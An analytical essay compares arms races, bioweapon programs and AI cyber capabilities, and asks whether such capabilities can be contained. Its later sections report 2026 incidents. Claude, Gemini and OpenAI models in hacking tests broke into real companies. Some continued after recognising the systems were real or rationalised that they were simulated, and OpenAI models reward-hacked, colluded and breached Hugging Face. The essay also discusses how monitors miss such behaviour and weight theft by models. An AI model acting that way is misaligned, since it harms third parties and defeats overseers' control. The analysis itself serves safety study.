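Britain and Germany both saw their fleets as protection. Jervis quotes Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, who said that a superior German fleet would let Germany's army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its fleet to use against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own fleet could seize German colonies and trade.

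The race is therefore evidence for both explanations. German ambition helped start it, and fear made Britain overestimate the German fleet. Britain's buildup kept it ahead, and by 1912 Germany was shifting attention and money to its army. Tirpitz's plan had failed by then, because the fleet had helped push Britain closer to France and Russia. Winning the naval race protected Britain from invasion but did not prevent the war.

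### Missile defense and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defense around Moscow, which eventually had 64 launchers. Some American analysts thought a separate Soviet air defense system was the start of a nationwide missile shield. The superpowers deterred each other by being able to destroy each other's cities, so a country with a defensive shield over its own cities might feel free to attack. Jervis explains that this is why some supporters of arms control opposed missile defenses for cities but accepted them for missile bases.

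The United States responded to Soviet missile defenses partly by putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target. From 1970 it replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs that carried three warheads each. This raised the number of warheads from 550 to 1,650 without adding missiles, so the Soviets would have needed many more interceptors to stop them.

The new warheads, developed in response to a defensive system, also made a first strike more attractive because they threatened the missiles each side relied on for deterrence. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and it takes two warheads to destroy one in its underground silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired its whole force would destroy only 500 missiles. With three, it could aim at all 1,000 using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

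The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors each, divided between two sites, and a later protocol cut this to 100 at one site. A separate agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. The treaty removed one of the main American reasons for putting multiple warheads on a missile, but the United States kept its multiple-warhead missiles, partly because they could hit more targets. The Soviet Union began deploying its own within a few years.

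A country that used AI to find and fix flaws in its own networks, while keeping the ability to break into everyone else's, could alarm its rivals much as a missile shield would. Its patches would alarm them less if it shared them, as makers of common software already do when they release a fix to everyone.

### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, after the United States renounced biological weapons. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on medicines but also developed weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, estimated that the whole Soviet program employed about 60,000 people at its height. Other estimates are lower, but nobody doubts that the program grew enormously after the United States gave up its own.

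The Soviet scientists and officials may not have believed this restraint was real. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the United States had merely hidden its program better. The United States may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had fed Soviet intelligence false information about a secret American biological program. Alibek says he changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of current weapons work.

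This is evidence that fear kept some people working on the program, but weaker evidence that fear led the government to expand it, because Alibek was not one of the leaders who made that decision. Some prominent Soviet biologists had also urged the government to exploit new methods in genetics, and military money helped them revive a field that politics had badly damaged. In Richardson's terms, the program may have had a large *g* and a small *a*.

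The Soviet case is the best evidence here against relying on restraint alone. But it doesn't show that keeping American biological weapons would have helped, because the Soviet Union had been developing such weapons for decades while the United States still had its own. If the Soviets continued because they doubted that the United States had stopped, the United States needed a way to prove it had, and the Convention had no inspectors. If the Soviet program would have continued anyway, the United States needed protection against the weapons, whether or not it made its own.

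### Racing to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, so *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

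Suppose that every team knows the others' skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the second team can overtake it by reducing its own caution to just below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile for the second team if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore prevent this only by choosing a caution no higher than

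$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1 if that is lower. When *e* is 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 90%.

More teams make a close race more likely. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead among *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), or a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If teams instead know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a caution of 1/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1. With *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

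| Number of teams | No team knows anyone's skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

On average, information makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when a small cut in caution could change who wins. The race is much safer when teams mind losing less. With two teams and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero if neither team knows any team's skill, including its own, and to 42% if both know everyone's.

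During the missile gap, by contrast, better information would have weakened the case for building more missiles, because American officials had greatly overestimated the Soviet Union. The teams in the model have no such bias, though information also reassures them when it reveals a large lead. Governments therefore have good reason to correct exaggerated fears, but publishing frequent scores for closely matched AI systems might make their developers less careful.

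The model also assumes that caution always slows developers down and that one winner takes the whole prize. Neither is quite true of AI for cybersecurity. An agent that often attacks the wrong system isn't much use to a customer, and several companies can sell similar models.

### A middling advantage for attack

Jervis thought that countries were worst off when attack had a large advantage and they couldn't tell offensive arms from defensive ones. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, argues that a moderate advantage for attack may be worse than a very large one.

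In one model, two countries choose how much of their resources to spend on arms and whether to attack. When defense is very strong, a few arms are enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, each country must spend more to deter the other, and eventually they fight. Extra arms make the most difference when neither attacker nor defender has much advantage, so wars near that point use the most resources and tend to drag on. If attack becomes easier still, striking first matters more than having a larger army, and wars become shorter and use fewer resources.

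The simplest version of the model also shows how an expensive peace can lead to war. Let *x* be the share of its resources that a country spends on arms, *v* the value of the issues in dispute, *c* the cost of war, *k* the value of ruling the other country, and δ the weight that each country gives to the next period compared with this one. If the countries divide the disputed issues equally in peacetime, attacking pays when the chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

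$$p > \frac{\delta(1-x) + v/2}{v - c + \delta(1+k)}$$

This example uses illustrative values of 0.5 for *v* and *k*, 0.3 for *c* and 0.9 for δ. If each country spends 20% of its resources on arms, attacking is worthwhile only with a better than 63% chance of winning. If each spends 50%, the threshold falls to 45%, because peace is worth less to a country when arms consume half its resources.

Bressler and colleagues urge caution about these results because leaders have often expected a quick victory and gotten years of fighting, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. A strong offensive advantage is also beneficial largely because one country conquers the other and no longer needs arms against it. A successful cyberattack rarely eliminates a rival, and nobody can safely conquer a country with nuclear weapons. AI could therefore make attacks easier, and so drive up spending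 on both sides, without producing a victory that would let the winner disarm.

### China and the United States in 2026

Officials in both countries describe the other country's AI as a threat. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned that they posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China and did not discuss China's own offensive operations.

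The American companies offer these models to selected defenders, but China has little reason to be reassured, because Anthropic excludes Chinese firms and China can't check what the US government does with the same tools. Jervis would expect a country to be wary when offensive and defensive arms look the same.

The American position is similar. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said keeping the American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. Each government can therefore cite the other's models as a reason to improve its own.

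The United States is also trying to slow China down. On November 16 it began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, because it thought China might be getting chips through them. China's foreign ministry called this coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy as it tried to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, this is a reaction to American chip restrictions rather than to American hacking models.

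American work may also speed up China's program even if it doesn't alarm China. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. China rejected the charge as a smear (Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026)). The foreign ministry's spokesperson said she had not read the reports, and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). If the accusation is true, the distillation counts against premise 3 whatever China's motives are.

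The two governments have also taken some steps to reduce the danger. They agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But as of mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

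On November 20, Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said the agreement covered "major" military operations, which might leave out a strike by a single drone. Neither version requires the two countries to give up any weapons.

None of this shows that China has expanded its offensive program because of American models. Chen's warning might reflect a government's real fear or its wish to justify a program it already wanted. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic described in 2025 were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. Martin also mentions leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' infrastructure. If the documents are genuine, American restraint alone would probably not have stopped that work.

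Better evidence would be a change from the earlier trend in China's spending, recruitment or use of zero-days after a major American release. The United States could also test the effect of restraint at fairly low risk by reporting more of the software flaws it keeps secret so they can be fixed, and publishing how many it reports. China could check some of those reports against the patches that followed, whereas the Soviet Union had no similar way to check Nixon's promise.

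## Can such a capability be contained?

Premise 4 is that the holder can keep control of the capability. A holder can lose control through an accident, an insider or a theft, and an AI system can also act outside its permitted bounds on its own. Biologists have decades of experience with accidents and at least one famous case of a suspected insider. AI developers have much less experience, but several lost control of a model during 2026.

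### Accidents with pathogens

An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat for 13 years, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had argued against the American weapons program, then led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometers away. Ken Alibek later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

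Meselson's team estimated that the laboratory released between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores. The laboratory was producing anthrax for weapons, which a defensive program has no reason to do. But Project Jefferson planned to make up to a gram of its modified strain, so a small quantity isn't reassuring by itself. The risk also depends on whether anyone puts the material into a form that drifts through the air.

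Another suspected accident involved influenza. In 1977 a strain that had not circulated for 20 years reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950. Flu viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so this one had almost certainly been frozen for most of the years in between. The disease was usually mild, and many older people were already immune, but a common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people.

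Nobody has established how the virus got out. Some scientists suspect a laboratory accident. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was more likely, because the virus appeared in several parts of China at about the same time. The American virologist Peter Palese had also written that a Chinese colleague told him of trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. Either way, the people who released it were probably trying to protect others from disease. Critics of gain-of-function research have often cited the outbreak, but if a vaccine trial caused it, it is weak evidence of how often viruses escape from laboratories.

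Laboratory records are more useful for that purpose. American laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins reported 11 staff infections from 2004 to 2010, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. But in 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the outbreak infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother.

In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated from American records that a high-containment laboratory has about a 0.2% chance per year of a staff infection. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with an enhanced flu virus would spread widely, which gave a yearly risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory. Ron Fouchier, who had made one of the altered bird flu viruses, calculated that an infection would spread beyond his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

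The two estimates differ so much partly because Fouchier counted his laboratory's extra safeguards and multiplied their effects together. Multiplying is correct if the safeguards fail independently. Ten such safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times. But one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. In 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria to less protected laboratories because they thought the bacteria were dead. This mistake bypassed the first laboratory's precautions and may have exposed dozens of people, though nobody fell ill.

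In the earlier example of a virus made to develop a vaccine, the expected benefit outweighed the danger only if the chance of an escape or theft over ten years was below 1 in 2,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate comes to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over ten years, before counting theft, so by their estimate the laboratory shouldn't make the virus. Fouchier's estimate is so low that the risk of an accident would hardly affect the decision.

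### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. The spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the same institute. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone.

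The FBI found four unusual genetic variants in the spores from the letters and looked for them in about 1,000 laboratory samples of the same strain. Eight samples had all four variants, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that this was consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it. For example, the same variants might have arisen separately in another culture. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, which included Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory shortly before the mailings.

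If the FBI was right, both the spores and the attacker came from a program meant to protect Americans from anthrax. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the spores belonged to a strain that laboratories kept for research, so they very probably came from a laboratory or from someone who had gotten the strain from one.

The attack led the government to spend much more on biodefense, which put more people in Ivins's position. By 2008, almost 15,000 people in the United States had permission to handle the most dangerous agents. Background checks and rules against working alone reduce the danger from each person. But vaccine research requires trusting people who have the skill to do harm, and a scientist who has passed every check may later become dangerous.

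### How a model can be stolen

A model is easier to steal than a missile because it is only a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in a little over two hours. The owner still has the original, so nothing appears to be missing. If the owner discovers the theft, there is no way to recover every copy.

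The developer also cannot monitor how a thief uses a stolen copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biology.

Developers can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold a model. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about three months, which gives the owner a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic began using such limits in 2025. They don't stop someone who carries out a drive or has permission to move the file.

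A model may leak without a break-in once its developer shares it, even with people the developer has chosen. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had put a copy on a public file-sharing network. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older model that Mistral had provided for early use. Neither model was a serious hacking tool.

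Attackers may not need a copy of a model to use it. In April 2026 a small group got access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was offering it only to selected organizations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond one outside vendor's systems. This was less serious than losing the model's parameters, because Anthropic could still cut the group off. But the group got in almost immediately, and the public learned of it from a journalist the group had chosen to tell.

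### How secure the leading companies are

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), is the usual starting point for judging protection against theft. Weights are the parameters a model learns in training. The report identifies 38 ways to steal them, from bribing employees to breaking into the building, and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

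| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough limit on the attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would take at least five years and help from national security agencies. They recommended keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely guarded systems and giving fewer people access to them.

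The clearest public commitments fall well short of level 5. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard with more than 100 security controls, meant to stop criminal gangs and most insiders. The company said the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted it. Google DeepMind recommended in its 2025 framework roughly level 2 for models that could greatly help cyberattackers, and level 4 only for models that could fully automate AI research. These are minimums, so actual protection may be better. OpenAI tightened access to its weights again in the summer of 2026, but outsiders can't easily check how secure any of the companies are.

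RAND also set its attacker budgets when attackers had to pay people for most of their work. AI agents can now do some of that work far more cheaply, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's Zero Energy tests. So a standard designed to stop a $10,000 attack in 2024 probably stops only attacks with smaller budgets now.

Sharing a model with defenders increases the risk of unauthorized use with each new partner, because every organization needs accounts that some of its staff or contractors could misuse. The risk of losing the weights may hardly change, since the developer can keep them in one place. Even the NSA, however, failed to protect its EternalBlue exploit, which attackers then used to spread the WannaCry ransomware in 2017.

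### Claude models that reached real companies

Cybersecurity tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models taking such tests broke into real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

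| Model | What it did | What happened when it met signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organizations' systems | Anthropic has not yet analyzed this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded one company's user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognized that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | It kept saying that it was in a simulation and carried on |
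| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and it seemed to believe this. By September, Anthropic had learned more and thought it had trusted Claude's stated beliefs too much. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the faulty setup.

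Its main evidence came from rerunning the Mythos 5 case with altered information. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after saying, correctly, that the test was simulated, so the 30% may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

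Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide what it had done, and that newer monitoring designed to block actions as they happen would reliably have caught the behavior. But a monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes. One that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

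### The cases at OpenAI, Google and Meta

Models at OpenAI escaped an environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of an internal research model got around the controls on a hacking test in July. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and, while looking for the test's answers on other companies' systems, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

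OpenAI gave several reasons for the behavior. Training had reinforced some complicated forms of cheating, and the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The models also adopted one another's goals, although some refused to take part. Many already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly treated it as insufficient, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

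The company had also run this test without the monitoring it used on much of its other work. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. One internal team had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand how serious it was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

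Google's case resembled Anthropic's. *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* (Menon, 2026) reports that Gemini models entered three real companies in May after the testing firm Irregular left an exercise connected to the internet. The invented target also had the same name as a real company. Google said the models did no damage and withdrew when they realized their mistake. It had informed the companies and federal authorities, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) quotes a Google executive as saying the company hadn't disclosed them earlier because "the model acted appropriately". Withdrawing was better than continuing, but the models had already broken in by then.

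Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service. It also blamed a configuration error at Irregular, which told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the fault was the same one Anthropic had described. Meta promised a full report after its investigation.

Fixing configuration errors isn't enough to contain a test that needs the internet. AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet to make them realistic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 attempts to compromise real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case an agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

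Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but the models had changed. An earlier model that got onto the internet could do little there. The disclosed damage was still limited, and the developers could stop the models because they kept control of the weights. Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere. But OpenAI's models gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and a model that can do that might someday help steal weights, including its own.

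*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes Anthropic has since made, including requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. These changes should prevent most repeats of the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, where the models went through an opening left by mistake. The OpenAI case is harder to prevent because the models found flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. A test of hacking ability gives the model a reason to look for such flaws, and a more capable model is more likely to find one.

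### Many holders

Even if each holder is careful, the chance that somebody fails grows with the number of holders. Suppose each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of an escape in any year. If escapes are independent, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{nT}$$

If each holder has a 1% chance of an escape per year, one holder has about a 10% chance of an escape over ten years. Five holders over ten years make 50 holder-years, so the chance of no escape is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%, and the chance of at least one is about 40%.

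| Yearly chance for each holder | One holder for ten years | Five holders for ten years | Twenty holders for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |

A government that considers only its own program would look at the first column of results. If its program leads four rivals to start their own, the second column gives a closer estimate of the danger it has helped create.

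Independence means that an escape from one holder makes an escape from another neither more nor less likely. The 2026 incidents were clearly not independent, because those at Anthropic, Google and Meta all involved tests by the same firm. OpenAI also reported a separate incident in one of that firm's tests. In the extreme case where all five holders always fail together, the chance of at least one escape over ten years is only 10%, the same as for a single holder, but any escape releases all five capabilities at once. The expected number of escapes is 0.5 whether the holders fail independently or together.

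Other connections increase the total risk. A thief who steals one hacking model can use it to break into the next company, and a competitor's progress may tempt a developer to skip a precaution. But an accident can also make other developers more careful. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to review its own tests.

Nobody knows the value of *p*, even roughly. Suppose five companies had each held a dangerous model for three years without an escape. Even if each company had an 18% chance of an escape every year, a record of 15 company-years without one would still occur about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that the yearly chance was below 1%, we would need about 300 company-years without an escape, which would take the five companies 60 years. By then the models and the attackers would be very different.

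The record so far includes break-ins, and it is incomplete. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by the time of its July report had not noticed the break-ins. The company's first search of about 141,000 test runs missed a set that contained the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission. A rate calculated only from confirmed cases would therefore probably be too low.

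The first search found six runs in which a model had broken into real organizations, or about one in 23,500. That is a low rate for a single test, but a company that runs 141,000 tests should expect several such cases. Most of them are far less serious than the theft of a model's weights or the release of a contagious virus. The calculation therefore needs a separate *p* for each kind of escape, and the expected loss depends on how much harm each would do.

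### When the capability exists anyway

Supporters of offensive AI have a good reply to some of these concerns. The ability to hack comes with general skill, so a company that trains a leading programming model has to protect it from theft whether or not the company ever helps a defender. Most of the danger would exist without an offensive program, so *E*, the expected loss from escape in the rule for building, should include only the loss that the program adds.

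For example, suppose a company has a 1% yearly chance of losing control of a model it would train anyway. If sharing the model with vetted defenders raises that to 1.5%, the sharing program adds only half a percentage point of risk. If the company then trains a second model especially for attacks, the program also adds the risk of losing that model. A thief would gain more from the second model than from the general one, though perhaps not much more if their skills are similar.

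This reply addresses less of the risk from testing. Anthropic thinks the behavior in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The danger came from removing the safeguards and telling the model to hack. Developers still have good reason to run such tests, because otherwise they would not know what capabilities they were guarding. But they could run the riskiest tests on networks with no route to the internet and accept somewhat less realistic results.

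A developer may also be unable to contain a model that needs containing. In that case, the sensible response may be to wait before training a stronger one. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold while it tested new safeguards. A company that accepts this reasoning can't assume that the next model's hacking ability will exist whatever the company does.

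The reply mostly fails for pathogens, because ordinary medical research doesn't produce an enhanced virus as a by-product. A program that makes one is therefore responsible for the whole risk of its escape. Likewise, an agency that keeps a stock of secret exploits is responsible for the whole risk of their leaking.

AI developers also have to contain a hacking model for less time than laboratories have to contain a virus. A stolen model is most useful during the head start, before attackers can download an equally good one. If five companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing such a model, the chance that at least one does so within six months is about 2.5%. The companies have to protect each better model they train, but the old ones gradually stop mattering. A virus can stay dangerous for as long as anyone has a sample. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storage room on the campus of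 the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them was still alive.
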